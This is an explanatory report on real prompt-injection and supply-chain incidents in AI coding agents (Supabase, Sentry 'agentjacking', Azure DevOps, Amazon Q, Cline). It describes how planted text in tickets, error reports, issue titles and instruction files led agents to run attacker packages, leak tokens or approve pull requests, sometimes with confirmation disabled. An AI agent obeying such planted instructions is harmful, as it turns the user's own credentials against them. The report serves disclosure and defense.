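Amazon released the main fix 22 days after Wiz's report, on May 12, and most installations received it automatically. Wiz published its findings on June 26. Neither company reported any attacks on users, so this case remains a demonstration, but The Hacker News gives the flaw's severity as 8.5 out of 10.

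Amazon Q now warns the developer about untrusted MCP servers and shows the command before running it. This is an improvement, but it relies on developers reading the warning and understanding the command. Wiz also recommends giving each new program only the settings it needs, which would limit the damage if someone approved the wrong one. Other researchers had found similar flaws in Claude Code, Cursor and the code editor Windsurf. These tools also treated a project's files as if the user had written them.

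Some configuration files contain instructions for the model instead of programs to start. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes one that Forever Security found in a customer's Downloads folder in October 2026. It looked like engineering guidelines for coding agents, but it directed OpenAI's Codex to connect to an attacker's MCP server and install a malicious package. Forever's software blocked the package. When the researchers reproduced the attack in isolation, in more than 90 percent of attempts Codex ran the program that the file specified.

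That rate is much higher than most rates for poisoned tool descriptions, although the tests are not directly comparable. One likely reason is that developers use these files to give agents standing instructions, which agents are supposed to follow.

### Plugin4Shell and the tampered Claude Code extension

Pinning is the usual defense against a tool that changes after review. Marketplaces for coding agents pin each plugin to a commit hash, a string that identifies one snapshot of its code. In September 2026, researchers at Air Security showed that four agents requested the pinned snapshot but did not check that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could substitute other code, and the agent would still report a clean installation of the reviewed version (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). The risk is high because plugins inherit all of the user's permissions and do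 not run in a sandbox (Red Hat, 2026). Anthropic fixed Claude Code and OpenAI fixed Codex. As of September 21, Microsoft had not fixed GitHub Copilot, and Google did not plan to fix the Gemini CLI because it was retiring the tool. No victims were reported.

The next month, an attack on Cursor's extension marketplace did reach users. For about 11 hours on October 29, the marketplace offered a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, and Cursor installs extension updates automatically by default. Cursor's *Security notice* reports that at most 5,000 users were affected. The malicious code sent the attacker details of each machine and tried to set up a permanent way to log in to it. On most machines the login failed because the extension lacked administrator rights. Cursor still told affected users to replace any credentials accessible from their computers.

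Cursor said the attacker used a stolen credential to place the tampered copy directly on the cache that served the marketplace (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). Anthropic had not built or published that copy, but users who checked the publisher's name would have seen nothing wrong.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company it used for AI training and for running models. According to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026), the key could only read stored records of past sessions with Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025. Some of those records still contained working API credentials, which the attacker used to enter other Cursor systems. This led to the stolen credential, which could be used to replace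 software on other people's computers.

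## Support tickets and error reports read by agents with production access

Companies also connect agents to the systems that run their products. When a developer asks an agent to list the latest complaints or find out why a page keeps crashing, the agent reads text that comes from customers or the running software. In 2025 and 2026, security companies demonstrated attacks on users of Supabase, Sentry and Azure DevOps by planting text in the data that the agents' tools fetched, without altering the tools. The agents had keys to a whole database or the same access as a developer.

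### Database keys that bypass access rules

Supabase hosts databases for websites and apps. An app's customers usually share one database, so developers write row-level security policies, which limit the rows of a table each user can read or change. For example, a policy on a table of support tickets can let customers see only their own.

Whether the policies apply depends on the key sent with a request. Supabase's *API keys* describes two main kinds. A publishable key can be included in a public web page because the database checks the policies on every request that uses it. A secret key, whose older form is the service_role key, gives full access to the project's data. The database assigns requests that use it to a role that skips every policy.

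Such keys have legitimate uses, such as letting a server read every customer's records to send monthly invoices. Supabase tells developers to use secret keys only in components they control, such as servers that run their own authorization checks. On such a server, fixed code determines which queries to run and for whom. An agent with the same key writes its own queries, and anything in its prompt can influence them. The key also identifies an application, not a person, so the database cannot use it to check whether a query serves the developer or a customer whose message the agent has just read.

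### The Supabase demonstration, mid-2025

In mid-2025 the AI security company General Analysis showed how a customer could steal integration tokens by filing a support ticket. Willison (2025) summarizes the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer used Cursor with Supabase's MCP server, which had the service_role key's access. The attacker, who could only file support tickets, filed one containing instructions for the coding agent. When the developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets, the agent could follow those instructions, read a private table of integration tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker could read them.

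Integration tokens normally let one service log in to another. The agent never disclosed the database key, but the attacker would have obtained other credentials that worked without the agent.

As in the GitHub demonstration, a single MCP server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The data left by a less visible route, because a reply in a support thread may reach only the customer and the support staff, while anyone can see a pull request on a public repository.

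### Supabase's response

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) stated that nobody had reported a leak of customer data through MCP. This is somewhat reassuring, but a victim might have trouble noticing a leak, since the agent's queries would look like the developer's own.

Supabase also denied that MCP bypassed row-level security. It wrote that the policies remained fully enforced, but conceded that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. The bypass came from the privileged role, not the protocol, and Supabase's own guide to its keys says that a secret key "bypasses" the policies. The dispute is mostly about wording, because the attacker could read the tokens either way.

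Supabase had wrapped query results in text that told the model not to follow commands inside them, tested this text on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers to spot dangerous content. It concluded that these steps had reduced the risk without eliminating it. Its current documentation still describes the wrapping as "not foolproof" and now uses a malicious support ticket as its example of prompt injection. Willison had asked for more explicit warnings of this kind.

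Supabase already recommended a read-only mode at the time of the demonstration. Willison credited Supabase for this and explained that the setting would have stopped the data from leaving, because the agent could not have added a message to the ticket. In read-only mode, the server runs each query as a database user that cannot change anything, and it disables the tools that create, deploy or delete things. Supabase calls prompt injection the number one concern even in this mode, because the agent can still read sensitive data.

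Developers also have to turn the setting on. In its instructions for the server, Supabase recommends both read-only mode and a limit to one project, and the connection addresses that its dashboard generates include them. But the basic example in the same instructions has neither, so it gives the agent write access to every project in the organization. Developers who register their own application for the connection must currently grant it write access to every available scope, so they can limit the agent's access only through the server's settings.

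Supabase's main advice was never to connect an agent directly to production data. In the same post, it acknowledged that this is difficult for many people who build apps with AI, because they develop directly on the production database and have no security team. The advice also rules out the task in the demonstration, since a test database does not contain current support tickets.

For that task, it would make more sense to send the agent's queries through the row-level policies. Supabase listed an MCP server of this kind among its priorities, and its instructions now point to one that connects an app's own users through the ordinary data interface. If the policies are sound, a planted ticket could then expose only the rows the current user is allowed to see, though for a support worker that may be a great many.

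### Agentjacking, June 2026

Sentry collects error reports from running software. When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, code in the page can send Sentry a report along with a key called the DSN, which allows sending reports but not reading them. Sentry treats the key as public because every visitor's browser needs it, so anyone can use it to report a crash that never happened.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack the company named "agentjacking", which relies on a coding agent reading an error report. The researchers submitted false errors containing text made to look like Sentry's own advice on how to resolve them. When a developer asked an agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server, treated the advice as genuine, and downloaded and ran a package that the researchers controlled.

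The package ran with the developer's privileges, so it could access AWS keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials on the machine. According to Propelex's *Every Step Was Authorized*, it confirmed this access and sent back only limited metadata. A criminal's package could have sent the credentials themselves.

Read-only access to Sentry would not have prevented this, because the agent only had to read from Sentry. The danger came from its ability to run commands on the developer's computer.

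### How much do Tenet's figures show?

Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports a success rate of 85 percent across the most popular coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. Forkast attributes the same figure to Claude Code alone. If Forkast is right, the figure doesn't measure how well Cursor and Codex resisted. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that agents ran the package even when they were instructed in their prompts to ignore untrusted data.

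Tenet also tried the attack outside its laboratory. It found 2,388 organizations with exposed Sentry keys that would accept a false report, and says agents at more than 100 organizations acted on one. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that these included a technology company worth about $250 billion, and that the technique worked on Windows and macOS and in automated cloud pipelines.

Sentry's keys are public by design, so finding them for 2,388 organizations mostly shows that those organizations use Sentry. An organization is at risk only if it also lets an agent read the error reports and run commands. The smaller number is better evidence, because Tenet's code actually ran in those places. Dividing it by 2,388 would not give a success rate, since many of the 2,388 organizations may never have had an agent read their errors.

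It is unclear whether the organizations knew about the test. Propelex calls them "consenting", while Infosecurity Magazine calls them real-world targets and does not mention consent. If they agreed in advance, some may have set up their agents for it, and the result would be weaker evidence of everyday practice. Otherwise, the test was more realistic, but a security company ran its code on other companies' machines without permission.

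Claude Code has its own checks on risky actions, but CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* describes agents that carried out the instructions without further authorization. Some users had probably approved this type of command beforehand. A developer who did see an approval prompt might also have accepted it because they had just asked for a fix and the command looked like one.

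CPO Magazine says it is unclear whether anyone has used agentjacking in a real attack. The demonstration seems to have reached many more outside organizations than the Supabase work did.

### Replies from the vendors

Tenet informed Sentry on June 3, six days before the date on Tenet's post. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged the problem but would not attempt a fundamental fix, which it described as "technically not defensible". Instead, it began filtering out one piece of text from Tenet's test, which does little to stop an attacker who uses different text. The article includes no response from Anthropic, Cursor or OpenAI, whose agents ran the code.

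Sentry has a reasonable case. It cannot require a login from every visitor whose browser crashes, and a false report can look just like a real one. GitHub's lockdown mode works because GitHub knows who wrote each issue and whether that person has write access. An error report has no author to check. Sentry could label report contents more clearly as outside text, but Supabase's experience with warnings suggests that this would make attacks succeed less often, not stop them.

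Tenet argued that the attack can now be caught only in the agent while it runs. Tenet specializes in securing autonomous agents, so this conclusion suits its business, although it also released a free configuration that hardens Cursor and Claude Code against such instructions. Its stronger point is that firewalls and similar products look for unauthorized behavior, and every step here was authorized. Even if the attack goes undetected, the same package can steal much less from a developer's machine that holds no production keys.

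### Azure DevOps, July 2026

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code, running build pipelines and keeping internal documentation. *Invisible Ink* (2026) reports that on July 21, 2026, the company Manifold Security published a similar attack on users of the service's official MCP server. The planted text was in a pull request description. A reviewer viewing the page in a browser could not see it, but the server passed it to the reviewer's agent.

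Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, notes that the agent acted with the developer's own permissions. Like the other two, this attack was a proof of concept, but it did more than leak data. In Rankiteo's *Microsoft*, the hijacked agent copies a confidential wiki page into a comment that the attacker can read, and it also approves the pull request its user was supposed to be reviewing and starts a pipeline in an unrelated project.

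GitHub's server had been removing hidden formatting from pull requests since the previous December. If Microsoft's server had done the same, the reviewer would have had a better chance of spotting the instructions.

### Routine requests and ordinary outsiders

The developers in these demonstrations asked their agents to list tickets, fix some errors and review a proposed change, which are the kinds of jobs people connect agents to such systems to do. The attacks did not require anyone to open a strange attachment or install an unfamiliar tool, so the usual advice to staff about suspicious messages would have helped little. To check the text first, a developer would have had to do much of the reading that the agent was meant to save.

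The attackers needed little access of their own. Sentry accepted a report from someone without an account. The Supabase attacker only had to be able to file a ticket, as any customer of the imagined company could. The Azure DevOps attack required somewhat more access, because the attacker had to be able to open a pull request. In a company's private project, the attacker may therefore be a colleague or contractor, who could use a reviewer's agent to get into projects that are closed to them.

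These differences affect what a vendor can filter. Microsoft could in principle withhold pull requests from people a project does not trust, as GitHub does with issues. A support desk can identify its customers, but they are all outsiders, and hiding their messages from the agent would leave it with nothing to summarize. Sentry often cannot identify the sender. For tickets and error reports, limiting what the agent can do after it reads the text is therefore more dependable than filtering.

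## The Amazon Q extension released with a destructive prompt, July 2025

In July 2025 an attacker added hidden code containing a prompt to the Amazon Q extension for VS Code, and Amazon released it in version 1.84.0. The code was intended to start an agent on each user's computer and have it delete the user's files and cloud resources. An error in the code prevented this, and AWS found no damage to customers. The attacker put the prompt in the agent product itself, whereas in the Supabase, Sentry and Azure DevOps demonstrations, someone planted text where a developer's agent would later read it.

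The attacker stole a GitHub token from the service that built Amazon's coding assistant extension, through a flaw in the build pipeline that involved no AI, and used the token to change the extension's source code. People often describe the incident as a prompt injection attack, but the prompt was only the payload. If it had worked, an agent on the user's machine would have done the damage with the user's own credentials, without the attacker needing to see them.

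AWS explained that the attacker had committed the code directly with the stolen token, so no reviewer had to accept it. Another common version of the story is that Amazon approved the change. Before AWS gave this explanation, Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, summed up the first press report by saying that a hacker submitted a pull request and Amazon merged it.

### How a pull request exposed the token

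AWS CodeBuild compiles, tests and packages software. It needs a token for the service that hosts a project's code, such as GitHub, so that it can fetch the code and start builds when the code changes. Many public projects have CodeBuild build every pull request automatically, before any maintainer has looked at it, which means running code that a stranger wrote.

AWS (2025) explained in bulletin AWS-2025-016 that code in a pull request could extract the GitHub token from the build environment. If the token had write permission, whoever took it could commit malicious code to the repository. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had reported the flaw. While investigating, AWS found that someone had already used it to take the token for two AWS repositories: the AWS Toolkit for VS Code, which contains the Amazon Q extension, and the AWS SDK for .NET.

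The token could write to these repositories as well as read them. Read access alone would have been of little use to a thief, because the repositories are public. In a companion bulletin, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS called the token "inappropriately scoped" and said that a release had automatically included the attacker's code. The compromised extension has the identifier CVE-2025-8217.

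Like the issue sorter, the build service was an automated system that had a privileged credential and processed submissions from strangers. It was more vulnerable, because a model may not follow an instruction in an issue, whereas a build normally runs the code it receives.

### From the first commit to the public warning

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, reconstructed the attack from GH Archive, a public log of activity on GitHub. His results appear in Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*. Combined with the publication time on AWS's bulletin, they give this sequence:

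| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 13, 20:10 | The attacker commits the destructive prompt |
| July 13, 20:30 | The attacker changes the script that packages the extension |
| July 17, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 |
| July 18, 23:21 | A pull request reverses the change to the packaging script |
| July 19, 03:58 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0 |
| July 23, 14:02 | 404 Media reports the attack |
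| July 24, 01:00 | AWS publishes its first bulletin (the evening of July 23 in Seattle) |

The attacker needed the second commit because the prompt had no effect while it was only in the repository. The altered script added the prompt to the public release but not to test builds, so tests would not have revealed it. Earlier on July 13, the same GitHub account had posted a complaint calling Amazon Q deceptive and useless. Bargury nevertheless told The Stack that he considered the attacker sophisticated because they had studied Amazon's build scripts, waited for a Sunday and disguised the change as routine work.

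Based on these times, 1.84.0 was the newest version for about 31 hours. Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, gives a much longer period, writing that Amazon learned of the problem from security researchers on July 23 and released 1.85.0 the next day. He does not give a source for the July 24 release date, and AWS's bulletin does not date the release. He may have inferred the date from the bulletin, in which AWS announced the new version when it was already July 24 in much of the world.

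July 19 is the better-supported date because it comes from a time-stamped GitHub release. Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* also reports that AWS removed the prompt on July 18. The GitHub release does not show exactly when VS Code's marketplace began offering the new version, but Quinn likewise estimated that the compromised version was the default for roughly two days.

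Somebody at Amazon evidently knew by July 18 that the code did not belong in the repository. Bargury noticed that three people had reviewed that day's change, which was unusual for the project, and Tom's Hardware reports that AWS also revised its rules for outside contributions that day. Users still running version 1.84.0 received no public warning for another five days.

Quinn complained that Amazon had withdrawn the version without a changelog entry or an advisory, and that he had learned of the attack from the press. AWS's page dates the bulletin to July 23, though AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) gives July 19, which would answer part of his complaint. In The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, a former AWS manager called the lack of communication arguably a bigger misstep than the malicious code,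 a judgment that is easier to make because the code failed. A few days later, after talking to people at AWS, Quinn praised its security teams in Last Week in AWS's *In the Bleak Theater of the Cloud* and mostly blamed how the company communicates.

### The attacker's story

The attacker told 404 Media that they had submitted a pull request at the end of June from "a random account with no existing access" and had then received "admin credentials on a silver platter". According to AWS, its build service ran the attacker's code in an environment that contained a token with too much access, and the attacker took the token.

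Both accounts begin with a pull request from someone Amazon had no reason to trust. The date of that pull request is harder to confirm. On his own site, mbgsec (2025), Bargury reported that he had searched GH Archive for June activity by the attacker's known account in the repository and found none. In a follow-up there, he reported finding no deleted pull requests from that month either. The attacker may have used a different account for the theft, or misremembered or invented the date. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) places the pull request on July 13, the day of the malicious commits.

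It is also unclear whether the token really had admin rights. AWS confirmed that its holder could commit code but did not list the token's permissions. Bargury concluded that the holder could commit to several related developer tools as well as Amazon Q. Through The Stack, he asked AWS for the list of permissions, the pull requests used in the theft, and the period when its repositories had been exposed. He also said that the CodeBuild flaw had affected more than the two repositories AWS named, and that other accounts seemed to have been probing for it.

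The attacker's GitHub account and its repositories are gone, and The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be having traces of the incident deleted. AWS may have wanted to keep others from copying the attack, but the deletions also make it harder for outsiders to check AWS's version of events.

### Did the code run on users' machines?

The prompt told the agent to delete the user's local files and then use any AWS profiles on the machine to delete stored data, shut down servers and remove user accounts. Code added to the extension would have started Amazon's command-line agent with this prompt and with confirmation requests turned off. The damage to AWS resources would have depended on what each user's credentials allowed.

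AWS's description of the outcome changed as it investigated. According to SC Media, its first bulletin said only that someone had attempted a potentially unapproved modification. iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* reports that AWS initially said the code had not affected production services or end users. AWSInsider quotes a revised bulletin in which AWS added that the code was improperly formatted and would not have worked. By July 25, AWS had acknowledged distributing the malicious code with the extension and said that a syntax error had prevented it from running.

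The security company Wiz says in *CodeBreach* that the payload did execute on users' machines but failed because of a typo. Toulas also mentions reports that it ran without causing harm.

According to Amazon's description in NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the injected code runs when the extension starts in VS Code, but a syntax error prevents it from successfully calling the command-line agent. The attacker's code therefore did run on customers' computers, as Wiz says, but the destructive part never began, as AWS says. Amazon rated the severity at 5.1 out of 10, which makes sense for the code as released but is a poor measure of what the attacker could have released.

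Quinn raised a different objection, doubting that AWS could know that no customer had been harmed. The prompt told the agent to record its deletions in a file on the user's own machine, which AWS could not inspect. He wrote this on July 23, before AWS had mentioned a syntax error, and the later explanation answers much of his objection. Everyone who installed 1.84.0 received the same faulty code, so if that code cannot start the agent, AWS does not have to examine each computer. AWS also published a checksum for the release, so anyone who kept a copy can confirm that they have the right file and test whether its code can start the agent.

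Inspecting version 1.84.0 cannot show whether the attacker used the token for anything else. No other tampering has come to light, but Bargury's questions about what the token could access and how long it was exposed bear on that possibility.

A defect in the attacker's own code protected users. The attacker told 404 Media that the prompt was defective on purpose, as a warning to see whether Amazon would publicly admit to poor security. The Stack also thought the error was probably intentional, but Wiz called it a typo.

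Estimates of the possible damage often start from the number of Amazon Q installations. ReversingLabs quotes Satyam Sinha, head of the security company Acuvity, who thought a working prompt could have caused destruction almost instantly across many environments, given nearly a million installations. SC Media reports 964,000 installations since the extension first appeared on the marketplace, but only people who received version 1.84.0 and could also run the command-line agent were at risk. No one knows how often the model would have followed the prompt, because the prompt never reached it. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* describes the actual risk of wiped computers as low.

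### Was this an ordinary supply-chain failure?

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust. Matt Moore, the chief technology officer of Chainguard, which sells protection against such attacks, told The Stack that "AI wasn't the problem. It was the bait." He blamed unmanaged credentials, poor isolation and a lack of layered defenses. Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told ReversingLabs that the fault lay in the infrastructure around the AI.

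They are right about how the attacker got in. The attacker could have stolen the token, committed the code and had it released automatically in the same way if the extension had only changed the editor's colors. The attacker also took the token for the repository of AWS's SDK for .NET, a conventional programming library. Moore's suggested protections are conventional too: credentials that expire quickly, signed commits, and branch protection, which can require a review before a change enters the main version of the code.

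The attacker didn't need an agent to cause harm. An editor extension can normally run programs with the user's permissions, and according to iTnews, the attacker could have used their access to run deletion commands directly or install software that steals information. Ordinary malware would probably have been more dependable, because an agent can refuse or misinterpret its instructions.

The prompt could plausibly have caused damage because Amazon's command-line agent could run commands, find the user's cloud credentials and work through a long task, and it had a setting that let it do all this without asking for approval. The attacker could describe a goal in plain language and leave the agent to work out what each machine contained. Rosario Mastrogiacomo of Sphere Technology Solutions told ReversingLabs that anyone who takes over such an agent's prompt or its updates can also take over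 its access rights.

The attacker's code would have started the agent with confirmation turned off, removing a safeguard that AWS relies on elsewhere. In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) dealt with separate flaws in which text planted in a file could lead the agent to run certain commands without human confirmation, and AWS treated confirmation as the remedy. This works when the attacker controls only text, but in July the attacker controlled the code that would start the agent, so even a careful user would have seen no approval prompts.

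MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, lists the Amazon Q case in a category for attackers deploying AI agents, according to a copy at PromptRiskDB. The entry describes how attackers may give such an agent excessive permissions and disable user interaction so that nothing blocks it.

Other attackers soon used similar methods. In August 2025 someone compromised Nx, a build tool with about four million weekly downloads. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) reports that the malicious version tried to steal credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, partly by using AI agents already on victims' machines, including Amazon Q, Claude and Gemini, with their built-in protections bypassed. In 2026 a compromised release of the VS Code extension for Trivy, a security scanner, contained code that used the local coding agent to collect and send out sensitive information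 (NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* (2026)). The flaw received a severity score of 10 out of 10.

These later attacks are evidence against treating the prompt as mere bait. Attackers who could already run ordinary code on a developer's machine also used the agent, presumably because it saved them work or drew less suspicion. Moore's remedies would still have prevented the Amazon Q release, but the vendor has to apply them. A developer who installs a vendor's extension cannot limit the permissions of that vendor's GitHub token, but can keep powerful AWS profiles off the machine where the agent runs, which would also reduce the damage from ordinary malware.

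### CodeBreach, August 2025

After the July attack, AWS added protections to CodeBuild against extracting tokens from the build environment. It warned that these had limits, because a build runs contributors' code, which can access whatever the build environment can. It therefore strongly advised customers not to automatically build pull requests from untrusted contributors. Customers could, for example, use a filter that starts builds only for approved GitHub users. AWS also recommended removing write permission from build tokens unless it was absolutely necessary.

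The Amazon Q incident led Wiz to check how well such filters worked. It found four active AWS repositories that built pull requests only for approved maintainers, but all four filters contained the same mistake, which let an outsider through. Wiz tested the full attack on one of the repositories, the AWS SDK for JavaScript, and obtained a GitHub token from its build environment. The protections AWS had added in July did not cover the part of the environment where Wiz found the token.

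The token belonged to an automated account that publishes new versions of the SDK. It gave Wiz full administrative control of the repository, so Wiz could have changed the main code directly, approved any pull request and taken the repository's stored secrets. The branch protection that Moore recommended would have done little to stop someone who could approve their own changes. The token also had admin rights over several related repositories, three of them private.

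The possible reach was much greater than in July. AWS releases a new version of the JavaScript SDK every week, and according to Wiz, 66 percent of cloud environments contain it. The AWS Console, the website where customers manage their accounts, also uses it. Wiz found the console running a version only 18 days old, so a malicious release might have reached pages that handle customers' credentials within weeks. Wiz sells cloud security and has an interest in a dramatic estimate, but it did demonstrate the takeover of the repository. It did not publish a malicious release, and it stopped before exploring the other repositories. The remaining three filters could have exposed three more GitHub accounts, including an AWS employee's personal account.

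Wiz reported the problem on August 25, 2025, about six weeks after the Amazon Q commits. AWS corrected the filters and revoked the token within two days. In September it added further protection for credentials in the build environment, and customers did not have to do anything. The two companies disclosed the flaw on January 15, 2026. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) described it as a misconfiguration of four projects, not a fault in CodeBuild itself. AWS said it had audited its other open-source repositories for the same mistake and had found no sign in its logs that anyone besides Wiz had exploited the flaw.

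CodeBreach involved no agent and no prompt, which is the best evidence for the view that Amazon's July incident was an ordinary supply-chain failure. It also shows how much a token's scope matters when another safeguard fails. The SDK's automated account needed some write permissions to publish releases, but that alone doesn't explain why one build needed a token with admin rights over several repositories. Wiz recommends giving each CodeBuild project its own token with only the minimum permissions.

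AWS has since added a CodeBuild option that holds a pull request's build until a maintainer approves it with a comment. Wiz considers this kind of approval step the most robust defense, because attackers may still find ways around protections inside the build environment. But the maintainer has to read the change closely. Wiz hid the code that took the token in a pull request that fixed a real bug.

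## The Cline package, from an issue title to an unauthorized release, 2026

Developers use Cline, an open-source coding agent, as an extension in VS Code and other editors, or as a command-line program (the CLI) installed from npm. On February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen publish token to release version 2.3.0 of the CLI, which used an ordinary install script to install another AI agent, OpenClaw, without asking the user. The theft most likely began when a prompt injection in the title of a GitHub issue hijacked an AI agent, which makes this the clearest public case of a prompt injection leading to a real release. Amazon's attacker had used a prompt as the payload, after getting in through a flaw that did not involve AI.

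### An issue sorter that could run commands

On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read and responded to each new issue. They used the Claude Code Action, a ready-made component for running Claude inside GitHub workflows. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly 30,300 workflow files on GitHub referred to the action in September 2026.

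The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in Cline's version within about ten days. Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the workflow copied the issue's title straight into the prompt. The agent could run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages. Khan pointed out that sorting issues requires only reading files and making a few calls to GitHub.

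Khan tested the attack on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own API key. In every attempt, an issue title got Claude Opus 4.5 to install software he controlled, though he does not say how many attempts he made. Installing a package can automatically run its scripts, so the model had no chance to inspect them first. In a later note, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Khan stressed that he had not tested openly on the real repository.

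### Why restricting the agent's token did not contain it

The maintainers had partly limited the agent's access. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), its GitHub token could only read the repository and write to issues. The only other credential the agent could reach directly was the API key for Claude. With the GitHub token alone, an attacker could have tampered with issues but could not have changed Cline's code or released anything.

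The agent's ability to run commands gave attackers another route, through GitHub's build cache. Workflows use the cache to keep files, such as third-party components, that they would otherwise download or rebuild on every run. Any workflow running on a project's default branch could read and write the same cache, even one that had not been set up to use caching. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* explains that the cache works outside the permissions maintainers set for a workflow, so the limits on the token did not block this route.

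Cline also had workflows that published a test version every night. They loaded components from the shared cache and had access to the project's publish tokens. An attacker who controlled the issue sorter could leave altered components in the cache and wait for a nightly workflow to run them. The attacker's code would then have access to the tokens, even if the issue sorter did not.

This weakness was well known. Khan (2024) had shown in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* that an attacker could use the cache to move from one workflow to another. At the time, workflows could keep writing to the cache for hours after a job had ended, which GitHub considered intended behavior. Khan reports in *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* that GitHub later stopped this and improved its warnings. GitHub's code scanner documentation now describes how altered cache files can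 carry an attack from an unprivileged workflow to a privileged one.

This kind of attack does not require an agent. In May 2026 an attacker used a pull request to TanStack, a set of web programming libraries, to plant files in a cache that the project's release workflow would load. At Cline, the agent opened this kind of attack to anyone who could write an issue title. Previously, outsiders had needed to find a workflow that ran their code or mishandled their input.

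Four months after the Cline release, GitHub stopped workflows from writing to the default branch's cache if someone without write access to the repository can trigger them (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). Opening an issue is such a trigger, so Cline's issue sorter could now read the cached files but not replace them. Some legitimate workflows also lose the ability to save files to the cache, and their maintainers have to move that step to a workflow that only trusted people can start.

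### Test releases used production tokens

The nightly workflows used three publish tokens: one for npm, one for Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace, and one for Open VSX, an independent marketplace that serves other editors. These tokens could also publish production versions, though maintainers might reasonably expect tokens in a test-release workflow to be limited to test releases.

Both extension marketplaces issue tokens per publisher, not per extension. Cline published its nightly and production extensions under the same publisher identity, so a token for one worked for the other. On npm, a project can restrict a token to one package, but Cline released its nightly and production CLI under the same package. Khan recommended a separate publisher identity and a separate npm package for nightly releases, each with its own credentials.

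Cline told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced its exposure. But the approval step covered only Cline's own release workflow, and someone with a publish token could skip that workflow and upload a version directly to the registry.

### From Khan's report to the release

The following timeline combines Khan's account with the release times in Cline's advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces. The time of the hostile issue comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) by Michael Bargury, who searched the public log of GitHub activity, as he had when reconstructing the Amazon Q attack.

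| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the issue sorter |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately through GitHub and by email |
| January 8 | Khan emails a Cline developer |
| January 18 | Khan messages Cline's chief executive |
| January 28, 03:51 | An unknown account opens the hostile issue |
| January 31 to February 3 | Cline's nightly release workflow fails in an unusual way |
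| February 7 | Khan emails Cline again and receives only a ticket number |
| February 9 | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the issue sorter |
| February 10 | An anonymous person tells Khan they hold working Cline credentials |
| February 11 | Cline tells Khan it has revoked all the old publish tokens |
| February 17, 11:26 | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 of the CLI |
| February 17, 19:23 | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
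| February 17, 19:30 | Cline marks version 2.3.0 as deprecated |

Cline left Khan's report unanswered for 39 days, then removed the vulnerable workflow within 30 minutes after he went public. If it had acted within four weeks of receiving the report, no agent would have read the hostile issue. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable" and promised to handle security reports faster.

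Somebody opened the hostile issue 12 days before Khan's article appeared, so the article did not prompt it, but his testing may have done so by accident. Khan confirmed that his copy of the repository had been public, and Bargury found issues there from January 2 containing attempts at the same attack. The hostile issue's title closely resembled them. Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the method by watching Khan's public activity while Khan was still trying to reach Cline.

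### The token that Cline failed to revoke

On February 9 Cline began replacing its publish tokens. It replaced the tokens for the two extension marketplaces, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline checked its work on npm's page for managing an organization's tokens, which did not list the exposed token and showed no active ones.

The next day Khan forwarded the anonymous message, whose sender claimed to have valid credentials for npm and Open VSX. Cline replied on February 11 that it had now replaced all three tokens and that the old ones no longer worked. It had also compared every release since December 21, including 41 npm versions, with its source code and records, and found nothing unauthorized. Those findings may well have been correct, but they covered only past releases and could not show that a thief was unable to publish a new one.

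After the unauthorized release six days later, Cline sent Khan a correction, acknowledging that he had warned it about this possibility and that it should have investigated more carefully. If someone at Cline still had a copy of the old token, trying to use it would have been a more direct test than looking for it on a list.

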